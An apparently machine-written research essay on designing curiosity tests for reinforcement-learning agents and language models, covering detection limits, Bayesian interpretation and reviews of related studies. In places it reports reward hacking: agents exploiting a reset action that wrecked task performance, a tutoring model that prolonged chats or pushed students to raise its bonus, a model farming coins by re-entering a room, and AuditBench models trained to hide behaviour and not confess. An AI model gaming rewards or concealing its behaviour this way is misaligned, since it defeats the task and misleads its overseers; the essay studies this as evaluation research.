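Environments without randomness are the clearest case in which behaviour cannot show whether an agent's bonus rewards surprise or information gain. Modirshanechi and colleagues work this out for an agent that believes each action always has the same result. If the agent knows ten states and gives each possible result a prior weight of 0.0001, the value they used for known states in their simulations, then before it tries an action the expected surprise is 2.30 nats and the expected information gain is 5.99. After one try, they fall to about 0.009 and 0.0008. Either bonus therefore gives the agent a reason to try every action once and little reason to repeat any.

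In the ordinary environments of Gruaz and colleagues, which had no random rooms, sinks or sources, agents seeking novelty, surprise or information gain discovered new states at very similar rates. An experiment meant to identify an agent's bonus should include something random that the agent can revisit, and run long enough for interest driven by one bonus to fade while interest driven by another would persist.

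A paid-information test already contains randomness, but one version of it may not be enough to show which bonus an agent has. Design A sells early news of a lottery result. At a price of 0.1 points, five of the seven agents whose behaviour was calculated earlier should never buy it, including the matched agent without a bonus. Design B sells a result that the agent would otherwise never see. It separates most of those five, but it does not distinguish the prediction-error agent from the agent that tracks each toss, because both buy on every trial.

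Those two differ when early news is free. The prediction-error agent should always choose the uninformative cue, while the agent that tracks each toss should have no preference. Each of the seven agents should therefore have its own pattern of choices if the two designs are used together and include some free trials. This calculation assumes that the agents make no mistakes. To find out how often the patterns would be hard to tell apart in real data, an experimenter could simulate the same agents with some randomness in their choices and fill in a confusion matrix for both designs.

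## How weak a drive the test can detect

An agent's curiosity bonus may be too small to change its choices noticeably, so a test can miss it and the agent will appear to have no curiosity when it has a little. Medical laboratories have the same problem with small amounts of a substance, so they report a test's limit of detection, the smallest amount it can reliably detect, along with its sensitivity and false-positive rate (the s and f of the earlier calculations).

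To find that limit, laboratories prepare samples whose content they know. In *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool*, researchers took 120 measurements of sputum without the bacterial substance they were looking for and 120 of sputum to which they had added a little. *Analytical Validation and Preliminary Clinical Evaluation of Plasma Carboxylesterase 1*, on a blood test for fatty liver, gives the usual calculation:

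limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × their standard deviation

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of weak samples

If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about 5% of blanks exceed the limit of blank, and about 5% of samples at the limit of detection don't exceed the limit of blank. In a curiosity test, the matched agent without the curiosity bonus is the blank, and the bonus is the added substance.

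### Setting the strength of the drive

The experimenter can build many versions of the agent that differ only in the bonus weight β, then plot how often each version gives up reward for information. This response curve shows how behaviour changes with the strength of the drive.

No animal study can produce this curve directly, because nobody can set an animal's curiosity to a known value. Bennett and colleagues recorded purchases falling as the price rose, but each person's drive was fixed at an unknown strength. The share of trials on which participants chose the information had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and the researchers had no known values to check how much of that spread came from curiosity. *A neural network for information seeking* reports that temporarily inactivating parts of monkeys' basal ganglia impaired their information seeking. This can weaken the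 drive, but not by a known amount.

Suppose an agent faces design B, which sells the result of a coin toss that the agent would otherwise never see. The price is c points, and b is the value of the result to the agent after weighting the bonus by β. If the agent follows the softmax rule, its chance of paying is

P(pay) = 1 / (1 + exp((c − b)/T))

where a larger T means more randomness. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* uses a rule of the same form, but its information bonus and noise are estimates from recorded choices. Here the experimenter sets both. For the agent that tracks each toss, a result brings 0.693 nats of information, so a β of about 0.072 makes b equal to 0.05.

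Let c and T both be 0.1. The matched agent, with b = 0, pays on 27% of trials, and an agent with b = 0.05 pays on 38%. With 100 trials each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.27 × 0.73/100 + 0.38 × 0.62/100) ≈ 0.066

The difference of 0.109 is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. With 400 trials each, the standard error halves, so the same difference is about 3.3 standard errors.

To turn this into a test, the experimenter needs a rule for passing. Suppose an agent passes if it pays at least 11 more times than the matched agent in 100 trials, or at least 21 more times in 400. An agent without a bonus then passes about 5% of the time by luck. The other chances of passing follow from the same normal approximation:

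| Value of the information, b | Trials on which the agent pays | Chance of passing with 100 trials each | Chance of passing with 400 trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.025 | 32% | 20% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

If reliable detection means passing 95% of the time, the limit of detection is about 0.09 points with 100 trials and 0.05 with 400. Halving the limit takes roughly four times as many trials.

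The price and the randomness matter as much as the number of trials. At a price of 0.3, both agents rarely pay, and detecting b = 0.05 takes about four times as many trials as at 0.1. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the number of trials needed by about 20.

If the agent's choices have no randomness, the curve becomes a step. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) calculates an example in which an agent must choose between one point of reward and an outcome that its designer prefers. The best choice switches abruptly when the weight on the designer's preference reaches about 0.72. Similarly, a perfectly consistent agent with b = 0.05 will always give up 0.04 of reward but never 0.1, however many trials it gets. The limit of detection for such an agent is the smallest amount of reward that the test offers it the choice to give up.

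Choices at a single price can't distinguish a weak drive from noisy choice, as with the softmax agent in Bennett's lottery. An agent with no bonus and T = 0.2 pays 0.1 for the information on 38% of trials, exactly as often as an agent with b = 0.05 and T = 0.1. On free trials they differ, because the curious agent chooses the information 62% of the time and the other agent 50%.

An experimenter should therefore vary the bonus, the randomness and the amount the agent must give up for information together. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) describes a similar check for a visual-contrast task. The researchers simulated data at nine values of each parameter, which gave 729 combinations for a model with three parameters.

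### What training does to the curve

The formula above assumes that a larger bonus always makes the agent more likely to pay, which may not hold after training. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) varied the weight of a novelty bonus in a grid with an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it.

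As the weight on the curiosity bonus rose from 0.003 to 0.01 and then 0.03, agents with one type of memory network reached the goal in 30%, 37% and 47.5% of attempts. Agents with another type did so in 17.5%, 12% and 13.3%. At a weight of 0.1, performance fell sharply, although the researchers trained only one agent of each type at that weight. Success rates depend on memory as well as on the bonus, so a response curve for curiosity should instead show how often the agent gives up reward to get information.

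Another version of the task comes closer to that because it penalized each step off the path by 1/128 of the reward for reaching the goal. Agents without a bonus soon stopped leaving the safe squares and never reached the goal in 20 million steps. Agents with a bonus kept taking penalized steps, averaging between 6 and 14 per attempt in the two types of network for which the researchers give counts. One bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step and the other only 0.3 times, yet both kept the agents exploring. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to outweigh the penalty to keep agents exploring.

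That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to a paid-information test. Knowledge of the path helped the agents reach the goal, so they had a reason besides the bonus to pay for it. The smaller bonus also rewarded only first visits, so it may have been well above its average when the agents chose to explore. To plot a response curve, an experimenter should record the size of the bonus at each choice instead of averaging it over training.

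Chance differences between training runs set another limit. Suppose the payment rates of agents with identical settings have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference in rate between one curious agent and one matched agent then has a standard error of at least 7 points, even with a million trials each. Training 20 agents of each kind reduces that part of the error to about 1.6 points.

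### When a count of choices misleads

Counting how often an agent chooses something can be misleading even when the experimenter knows exactly what reward that choice brings. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used an automated search to find intrinsic rewards that helped agents learn. Each agent had four "needs", which fell when the agent saw a new view, picked something up, dropped it, or opened or closed a door or box. The intrinsic reward was the fall in a weighted sum of the squared needs.

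Metoyer then retrained agents with the chosen reward on a task of finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Twenty agents had an extra action that reset every need to zero and gave them the whole remaining drive as reward at once. For another 20, the same action did nothing. The working reset lowered the average success rate over training from 82.9% to 13.6%, and only 4 of the 20 agents with it solved the task, compared with all 20 of the others.

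In the last tenth of training, the agents with the working reset pressed it on 7.9% of steps, while the agents for which the action did nothing pressed it on 0.004%. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would have pressed it on 14.3% of steps. An observer who looked only for above-chance pressing would therefore have missed this difference and concluded that the reset had no attraction, even though the task performance of the agents with the working reset had collapsed.

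Metoyer treats the fall in learning as the main evidence and the number of presses as weak evidence either way. The study's planned criterion for tampering included more than one press per episode. The agents easily met that threshold with about 39, but a random agent would also have met it because failed episodes are long. Metoyer also concludes that searching for a good reward gave no protection against an exploit that was absent during the search.

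An agent can press rarely even when the reward is large, because one press collects everything available. Three of the four needs never grew back, and the fourth took about 258 steps to refill completely, so pressing again soon afterwards brought almost nothing. Similarly, the number of purchases in a paid-information test depends partly on how quickly an agent's bonus runs out.

A simple count isn't reliable even with a matched agent. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an earlier study of a hand-designed reward, reports one setting in which agents pressed a working reset on 9.6% of steps and a useless one on 8.1%. Yet none of the 20 agents with the working reset solved the task, while all 20 with the useless one did.

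That study also varied the price of pressing, with 20 agents at each price:

| Price per press | Steps on which the agents pressed (median) | Agents that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 4.3% | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 20 of 20 |

The agents clearly responded to the penalty for pressing, but their presses don't measure how much the reset was worth to them. On a small version of the grid, the best policy at a penalty of 0.01 pressed once per episode, but the trained agents pressed about 27 times. Metoyer also shows that an agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in total reward, while every layout checked had a solution worth more. The agents therefore failed to learn the behaviour that would have earned them more reward, so an experimenter couldn't use what they did to measure the strength of the drive.

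### What a pass or a fail is worth

The earlier calculations of what a result is worth started from even odds, but curiosity may be much rarer than that. If its probability before the test is p, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass as

P(curious | pass) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are curious, so p is 10%. A test with 90% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate passes 90 of the curious systems and 180 of the other 900. A third of the 270 passes come from curious systems, so a pass raises the probability that a system is curious from 10% to 33%. With a 2% false positive rate, only 18 incurious systems pass, and the probability rises to 83%.

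People often confuse a test's sensitivity with the probability that a positive result is correct. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that is positive for about 86% of men with prostate cancer. The probability that a man who tests positive has cancer also depends on how common the cancer is and how often healthy men test positive.

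A fail can be even less informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are curious. With 30% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate, 70 curious systems and 720 incurious ones fail. The probability of curiosity after a fail is then 70/790, or about 9%, barely below the initial 10%. Raising the sensitivity to 90% would lower that probability to 1.4%.

The 10% is an assumption, because nobody knows how many language models are curious and there is no agreed way to count them. *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* discusses a similar dispute over starting probabilities in medicine. People who start from different probabilities can agree on how strong the evidence from a pass is and still reach different conclusions. With 90% sensitivity and 20% false positives, a pass raises a starting probability of 1% to about 4%, and one of 50% to about 82%.

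The false-positive rate also takes work to establish. The 5% in the earlier table covers only passes due to luck in a comparison with the matched agent. An experimenter has to run separate tests on agents that buy information for reasons other than curiosity, such as habit or savouring. If none of 14 independent runs of a negative control passes, the experimenter can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 20%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 2% takes 149 runs without a pass.

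*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out that a test's sensitivity also varies with how severe the disease is in the patients examined. In the coin example, the test with 100 trials detects 97% of agents with b = 0.1 but only 20% of those with b = 0.025. An experimenter who calibrated it only on the stronger agents would greatly overestimate how strongly a fail counts as evidence against a weak drive. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, add that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity (fewer false positives) where it is rare.

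Control samples can also make a test look better than it is if they skip a step that is difficult for real samples. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* describes this problem in blood tests for tumour DNA. Artificial DNA may perform well in the later stages without showing how much real DNA the laboratory loses during extraction, which distorts the estimated limit of detection. Similarly, a small reinforcement learning agent can receive the price as a number, whereas a language model has to work it out from written instructions. Sensitivity and false-positive rates measured on simulated agents apply to a language model only if the test works the same way on both, and running the simulated agents more times can't establish that.

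## Whether a training bonus leaves a drive in the finished agent

The curious agents in the earlier calculations still receive their bonus during the test. Developers normally train a language model, fix its weights (the numbers that determine its output) and then release it. Even if the developer used a curiosity bonus in training, nothing computes that bonus when an experimenter runs the finished model. As *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out, an agent only acts after such a cut-off, whereas people go on learning while they act. The most familiar curious agents are therefore positive controls for systems that still receive a bonus during the test, which language models rarely do.

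### Live agents, frozen policies and memory

An experimenter could test any of three agents:

- **A live agent** is still learning, and its program computes the bonus at every step.
- **A frozen policy** learned with the bonus, but its weights no longer change and nothing computes the bonus.
- **A frozen policy with memory** also has fixed weights, but it keeps a record of the current episode, so its choices can change as it finds things out.

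In design B, which sells an otherwise hidden coin result, a live count-based agent buys about 100 times at a price of 0.1 points and then stops. If it trains for 10,000 trials and chooses at random on 10% of them, the random choices add about 500 purchases. The bonus for the next purchase falls to about 0.04 points, so buying loses about 0.06. If an experimenter freezes the policy at this point, the agent never buys and behaves exactly like the matched agent without the bonus.

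Freezing the same agent after 50 purchases instead makes it buy on every trial of the test. When training stops, the next purchase would bring a bonus of 0.14 points, so the policy favours buying, and nothing lowers the bonus after that. How often the agent buys therefore depends on when its training ended.

With a single fair coin and the same price, the bonuses fall into two groups:

| Bonus used in training | Live agent | Policy frozen after long training |
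|---|---|---|
| Count-based | Buys about 100 times, then stops | Never buys |
| Information gain about the coin's bias | Buys three times, then stops | Never buys |
| Prediction error | Buys on every trial | Buys on every trial |
| Information gain about each toss | Buys on every trial | Buys on every trial |

The last two bonuses reset with each toss, so buying is still the best choice when training ends. Whether the frozen policy then has a preference or only a habit depends on the prices used in training. If the price was always 0.1, training did not reward the network for responding to price, and it may keep buying at 0.5. If prices ranged from 0 to 0.5, the best policy for the prediction-error agent is to buy below 0.25 and not above it. A frozen network that has learned this rule will respond to the price even though nothing computes a bonus.

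A frozen policy without memory can't detect that an option has stopped revealing anything. If the experimenter replaces the results with blank screens and leaves the menu unchanged, the policy will keep giving up reward to choose that option. An agent still training on a prediction-error reward would soon stop, because it would learn to predict the blank screens.

There is some evidence that exploration learned from a bonus can carry over to new environments. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites the original work on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, in which the exploration policy sped up learning on game levels the agent had never seen. This doesn't show that the agent would give up reward for information it couldn't use.

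A frozen policy can imitate a live agent much more closely if it has memory. Suppose a designer trains a network with memory on thousands of coins, each with a different unknown bias, and rewards it for information gain about the bias. If each result it views subtracts 0.1 from its reward, the best policy is to view the first three results for each new coin and then stop. The frozen network can do the same because its memory holds the results it has seen.

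*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* describes policies trained in much this way, with no task reward at all, to explore new environments from a familiar family. The reward came from a second frozen network, ρ, which predicts each observation from the record so far. An observation s_t earned the amount by which it improved the predictions of everything that followed:

r_t = Σ [log ρ(s_t′ | full record) − log ρ(s_t′ | record without s_t)]

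where the sum runs over all later steps t′. The paper proves that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions equals information gain in every environment. One reason is that an observation can help to predict the next one without revealing any general rule, as when someone seen in the hallway turns up in the kitchen. The difficulty goes away when responses depend on the action and a hidden rule but not on the current state. A coin of unknown bias meets that condition.

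A language model resembles the frozen policy with memory, because its weights stay the same while its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, holds the earlier trials. But a language model can learn to explore without a curiosity bonus. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model up to three attempts at each task and counted success on a later attempt towards the reward for earlier ones. After each failure, the model wrote a reflection to guide its next attempt. It outperformed models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. Because only task reward shaped its exploration, it would make a good negative control for curiosity tests on language models.

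### Whether fixed weights rule out curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language model agents don't explore curiously but "explore stochastically". Once training ends, a language model is a fixed function from a context to probabilities for the next piece of text. Raising the randomness, searching through several lines of reasoning or retrieving documents changes the input or the sampling, but the function remains the same. For Amayuelas and colleagues, a curious system must meet four conditions:

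- **C1, predict the environment:** it forecasts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, as opposed to what it will itself write.
- **C2, update from interaction:** those forecasts improve within the episode because of what the system observes.
- **C3, act to learn:** it chooses actions partly for how much they should improve the forecasts.
- **C4, retain the improvement:** what it has learned remains available after the observations have left the context window.

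A fifth condition, that the system choose for itself what to investigate, applies only to open-ended curiosity.

They call the category "computational, not behavioral", meaning that a system belongs to it because of how it works. The paid-information test can therefore pass systems that don't meet their definition and fail systems that do. A frozen policy that buys every coin result passes the test but fails C2, because its forecasts never improve. A live agent seeking information about a coin's bias could meet all four conditions and still refuse to buy, because it has nothing left to learn about that coin. A count-based agent fails C1 because it only counts visits and makes no forecasts.

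On this view, a system with fixed weights can still qualify, because the language model may be only one part of it. Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of WorldLLM, which keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them after each observation and chooses actions based on where its predictions fail. They say it meets all four conditions without any change to the weights.

The opposing view is that learning within the context window is already enough. A language model that reads a record of 20 tosses with 15 heads can give heads a higher probability on the next toss, so observation has improved its prediction. Some researchers describe this as implicit Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such learning can satisfy C1 and C2. They object that an ordinary model doesn't choose its actions for what they would teach it, which fails C3, and that it loses the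 improvement when the text leaves the window, which fails C4. Reinforcement learning does change a model's weights, but they reject this as a reply because the changes come between episodes and can't respond to what the agent has just seen.

C4 seems the weaker of the two objections. Someone with severe amnesia who asks what is behind a door, and forgets the answer within the hour, still wanted to know. A session of the paid-information test can also fit into one context window, so the test doesn't require longer memory. Training can affect C3, since a policy that learned to maximise information gain across many environments chooses actions for what they reveal. Amayuelas and colleagues count that work as a step towards C3, though they note that it succeeds only when actions don't change the environment.

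Their definition is computational, but they also propose a behavioural test of each condition for systems whose workings are hidden. For C2, an agent's forecasts should improve more after it receives a set of observations than the forecasts of a control agent that doesn't receive them. For C4, the improvement should remain when the context is cleared but disappear when the stored memory is wiped too. The paid-information test applies only to C3. Their own test of C3 also requires switching off the intrinsic signal. A frozen policy no longer has that signal, so the experimenter has to train a second copy without the bonus and compare the two.

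### Whether the reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives another reason to doubt that a bonus leaves a matching drive. When an action brings reward, the training algorithm changes the network so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. This process doesn't require the network to represent the reward or aim for it. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen the computations that led the robot to do so, which were probably about rubbish and bins. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

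Turner argues that if training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution similarly selected for reproductive success, yet people pursue many other things.

A curiosity bonus can teach an agent to follow a cue that accompanies information instead of seeking information itself. If the informative option in training was always a blue button, the bonus would reinforce pressing blue buttons as strongly as finding things out. An agent that had learned only to press blue buttons might seek no information in a test without them, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the test had missed a curious agent. Varying the colours, positions and wording throughout training makes this less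 likely.

These agents could still serve as positive controls despite the argument, because a control doesn't have to value the bonus itself. An agent that would give up the bonus to get the answer isn't a reward optimizer, but it has the preference the test is meant to detect. Turner expects agents to come to value things that accompanied their reward, and information could be one of them.

Critics dispute how widely the argument applies. One reply in the comments is that training selects policies that get a lot of reward, and a system that understands its situation well can get more by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by just completing the task, because the two sometimes differ. Another is that the essay covers only agents that learn a policy directly from reward, without planning ahead. An agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward does pursue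 that reward, including any curiosity bonus that is still active.

Language models complicate the question further, and Turner says he had not yet analysed them. A pretrained model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward and curiosity. Later training could therefore strengthen an existing idea of seeking reward, and a curiosity bonus might reinforce an existing idea of how a curious person behaves. That idea could carry over to new situations better than a habit of pressing blue buttons, but it would also make a desire for information harder to tell from an imitation of one.

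### Language models trained with a curiosity bonus

Developers have already given language models rewards that they call curiosity. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, trained a small model from the Qwen family on mathematics problems. They rewarded correct answers and added a bonus for answers that the model itself found improbable:

B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(o_t | question, earlier text)

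Here π is the probability the model gave to each piece of text o_t in its answer, and T is the number of pieces. Before scaling, the bonus would be about 0.11 if every piece had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every piece had a probability of 0.5. Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward so that a wrong answer could not score well just by being unusual.

The bonus's effect on average accuracy across four sets of problems depended on its schedule. Accuracy was 48.2% both without the bonus and with it at full strength throughout training. Reducing the bonus gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the curve, and keeping it high at first and then removing it abruptly gave the best result, 50.6%. The best model therefore spent the last part of its training without any reward for unusual answers, which may have weakened any drive to produce them that it had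 acquired.

Amayuelas and colleagues object that this bonus measures the model's surprise at its own writing, whereas C1 concerns the environment. This is a strong objection to using the model as a positive control. A mathematics problem doesn't respond to the model or hide anything the model could choose to uncover, so the training gave it no occasion to seek information. If the model refused to buy the result of a coin toss, that would be very weak evidence about the test. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy, the variety of the answers and how well confidence matched correctness, but not information seeking.

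Other methods have the same limitation. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a curiosity reward for reasoning steps that the model considered unlikely. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several more, including a version of random network distillation that rewards unfamiliar solutions. Dai and colleagues also tried sorting answers into cells by meaning and counting them, but most answers landed in the same few cells.

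A bonus for learning about another person comes closer to what the test measures. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a language model to teach simulated students, each with one of two learning styles. After every exchange, a separate model estimated the probability of each style from the conversation, and the teacher received a bonus for any rise in the probability of the correct one. After about 10,000 training steps, the teacher had learned to ask about the student's style in its first turn. Compared with a teacher without the bonus, an automated judge preferred its personalisation in 75% of comparisons, but preferred its conversations overall in only 40%.

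Wan and colleagues cite a theorem, stated for endless conversations, that a bonus of this form, which rewards only changes in the guess, leaves the best policy unchanged. A perfectly trained teacher would then give up nothing for information that couldn't improve its lessons, so it would be useless as a positive control. In a conversation that ends, however, the bonuses add up to the final probability minus the initial one. A teacher that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.95 collects 0.45, or about 4 points at the weight of 9 they used. The bonus can therefore make the information worth something in itself, unless the trainer subtracts those points at the end.

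The teacher learned different habits when the bonus changed slightly. When the bonus rewarded the accuracy of the guess at every turn, instead of improvements in the guess, the teacher learned to prolong the conversation. When the bonus rewarded certainty whether or not the guess was right, the teacher sometimes pushed the student towards one style. In one conversation it insisted on hands-on activities although the student had asked for stories. Prolonging the conversation could score as stronger curiosity on a test that counted questions or measured conversation length.

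*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on lasting effects. The researchers listed things worth discovering in text-based environments, such as a simulated household, and rewarded language models for the share they found. Most training attempts rewarded completing a task, but one in six had no task and rewarded only exploration. The researchers then gave the models ordinary tasks without a separate exploration phase and examined the failed attempts. In these attempts, models with exploration training sought information more often than models trained on tasks alone (7.5% against 1.0%) and repeated themselves less (24.9% against 63.4%).

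Training on tasks alone instead reduced free exploration. One model discovered 28.5% of the listed items before such training and 18.8% after. Engländer and colleagues likewise found that narrow fine-tuning made agents less likely to investigate unexpected finds.

These results suggest that a reward for exploring can change what a language model does after the reward is removed. They don't show that the model values information for its own sake, because information also helps it complete household tasks. The comparison of failures is also imperfect, since the two kinds of model failed at different tasks. To turn the exploring model into a positive control, Ye and colleagues or others would have to attach a penalty to looking and make sure that what the model found could not help with the task. Wan and colleagues could run a similar test with a teacher whose lesson was already fixed.

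A model that really does prefer information in the household environment might still not show that preference in a lottery. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that trained agents coped with harder versions of a familiar environment but not with different environments. An experimenter who trains a curious model should include lotteries in the training, or at least several unrelated kinds of task.

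### Models with a planted preference

An experimenter can also skip the bonus and train a language model directly to make the choices a curious subject would make. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained preferences of known strength into OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between products of one type, such as flats or refrigerators. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each feature of the product. They showed the models 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

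Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices for the same characters and estimated the weights from those choices. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

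The same method could give a language model something like an adjustable β. An experimenter could train four copies on choices between options that differ in points and in the number of bits they reveal, with a bit worth 0, 1, 3 or 10 points depending on the copy. In design B, the copies should give up at most 0, 1, 3 and 10 points, respectively, for the one-bit result of a fair coin toss. The first copy serves as the matched control, and the other three provide a response curve. The copies would also work from the same written instructions as an ordinary language model.

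If the test ranked the four copies correctly, that would show it can detect a stable preference for useless information in a language model with fixed weights. It might still miss curiosity that nobody planted, which could be weaker or appear only in certain situations. The copies might also be acting out a character. Plunkett and colleagues asked their models to imagine being characters such as Macbeth, and the planted preferences belonged to those characters. This may not matter for checking the test's sensitivity, because a model that consistently acts out a preference should make the same purchases as one that has it. It does matter for anyone who wants to conclude that the model itself is curious.

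How the preference is planted can also change how easily a test finds it. Some of the 56 models in *AuditBench* learned their hidden behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and others from documents that described it, and all were then trained not to confess. With the most successful tool, an automated investigator identified the behaviour in 83% to 87% of its attempts on the models trained on documents. On the models trained on demonstrations, the same tool did only modestly better than ordinary conversation, and this advantage largely disappeared when the training against confessing was more effective. This is a reason to plant the preference for information in at least two ways and to report the test's sensitivity for each.

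The experimenter must also make the training choices different from the test, or a success will show only that the model remembers its training. But if they are too different, the preference may not carry over. Suppose the copy trained to value a bit at 3 points refuses to give up 1 point to learn the result of a coin flip. The experimenter can repeat the offer in the format of the training choices, with the number of bits written beside each option. If the copy now accepts, it has kept the preference, and the original instructions probably didn't make clear that it could trade points for information.

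## What curiosity tests on language models have measured, and with what controls

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a paid-information test of a language model. Researchers have instead asked models to rate their own curiosity, let them see answers for free, counted the questions they asked users, charged them for entering rooms, and left useful files where the models would find them. None of these studies included a model known to be curious, but some had other checks that could be used in a paid-information test.

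### Ratings, word puzzles and questions

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did Apple Fall*, gave nine language models a curiosity questionnaire written for people. The questionnaire has 24 statements in six groups, and each model rated from 1 to 7 how well each statement described it. On the statements about enjoying new experiences, GPT-4o averaged 6.58 and DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 7.00, compared with 5.03 for people. On thrill seeking, all nine models scored below the human average of 4.93.

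The researchers then ran three behavioural tasks. In a word game, the model filled in missing letters and chose whether to see the correct answer. In an imaginary submarine, it chose between a window with a known fish and a window with a random one. In the third task, it chatted for ten rounds with a stranger played by another language model, and the researchers counted its questions. Most models looked more curious in the word game and the chat than in the submarine, where people scored highest.

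The word game comes closest to testing whether a model will give something up for information, because seeing the answer brought no reward. But the model didn't have to give anything up to see it, so a slight preference for one wording could decide its choice. In the published example, the model declines by answering "No, I think I know the answer". A model that was unsure of its guess might ask for the answer only because declining would be inaccurate. It might also ask because it expects the answers to help with later words.

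Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour does not reflect an intrinsic trait of curiosity. They cite inconsistent ratings and the effect of personas, since Qwen2.5-7B rated itself very differently when told to be a curious student or a human with no emotions. This evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. An actor playing someone without emotions would also fill in the questionnaire differently. The consistency measure is also flawed, because DeepSeek-V3.1 got a perfect score on a group of statements to which it always answered 7.

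In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) classified the questions that assistants asked users in four public collections of ordinary conversations. Some questions explored a subject (such as "Why did this happen?"), and others served the task (such as "What format should I use?"). Between 17% and 28% of the questions were exploratory. In one collection, people had written the assistant's replies, and the share of exploratory questions fell in the same range. The share may therefore depend more on the role of assistant than on the curiosity of whoever fills it. Borah and colleagues say they are describing behaviour, not an internal state.

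### Rooms with an entrance fee

Tagliabue and Dung (2025) attached prices to a model's choices in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, a study of AI welfare rather than curiosity. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about. Each model then explored four virtual rooms of 20 letters each. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. On a tour, the model saw the first 25 words of every letter.

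Each model played ten sessions under each of three conditions, 90 sessions in total. In the first, movement was free. In the second, the model received 200 coins and, after reading four letters, had to pay 20 coins to enter the favourite room, 2 to enter the criticism room and 10 to enter either of the others. In the third, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table gives the average number of letters that two of the models read per session.

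| Model and condition | Favourite topics | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free movement | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4, entry costs coins | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4, entry earns coins | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4, free movement | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4, entry costs coins | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4, entry earns coins | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 read the most letters in its favourite room under all three conditions, but these figures do not show how much it would give up to read there. The averages can include letters it read before the fees began. Once they began, 200 coins covered ten visits to the most expensive room, and a single fee let the model read as many letters there as it liked. The coins had no other use, and Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge in a footnote that they gave the models no reason to save or spend them.

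The third model, Sonnet 3.7, showed almost no preference between the rooms when movement was free. But when entry earned coins, it repeatedly walked in and out of the criticism room, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

Tagliabue and Dung argue that their measures are more vulnerable to false negatives than to false positives. A model that shows no stable preference may have none, or the test may not suit it. Tagliabue and Dung consider agreement between a model's statements and its choices credible evidence, provided the model can have welfare at all. But the favourite topics came from the model's own answers, so a simpler explanation could be that a habit of producing text about consciousness shaped both what it said and which letters it read. The study had no positive or negative control, so its error rates are unknown. As a curiosity test, it has a further problem, because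 the rooms differed in topic and not in how much the model still had to learn.

### Files that would have solved the task

Engländer and colleagues found that agents often came across a complete solution to their task and ignored it, even though the information was useful and took no extra effort to get. They also tested several other explanations for this result, which makes the study helpful here.

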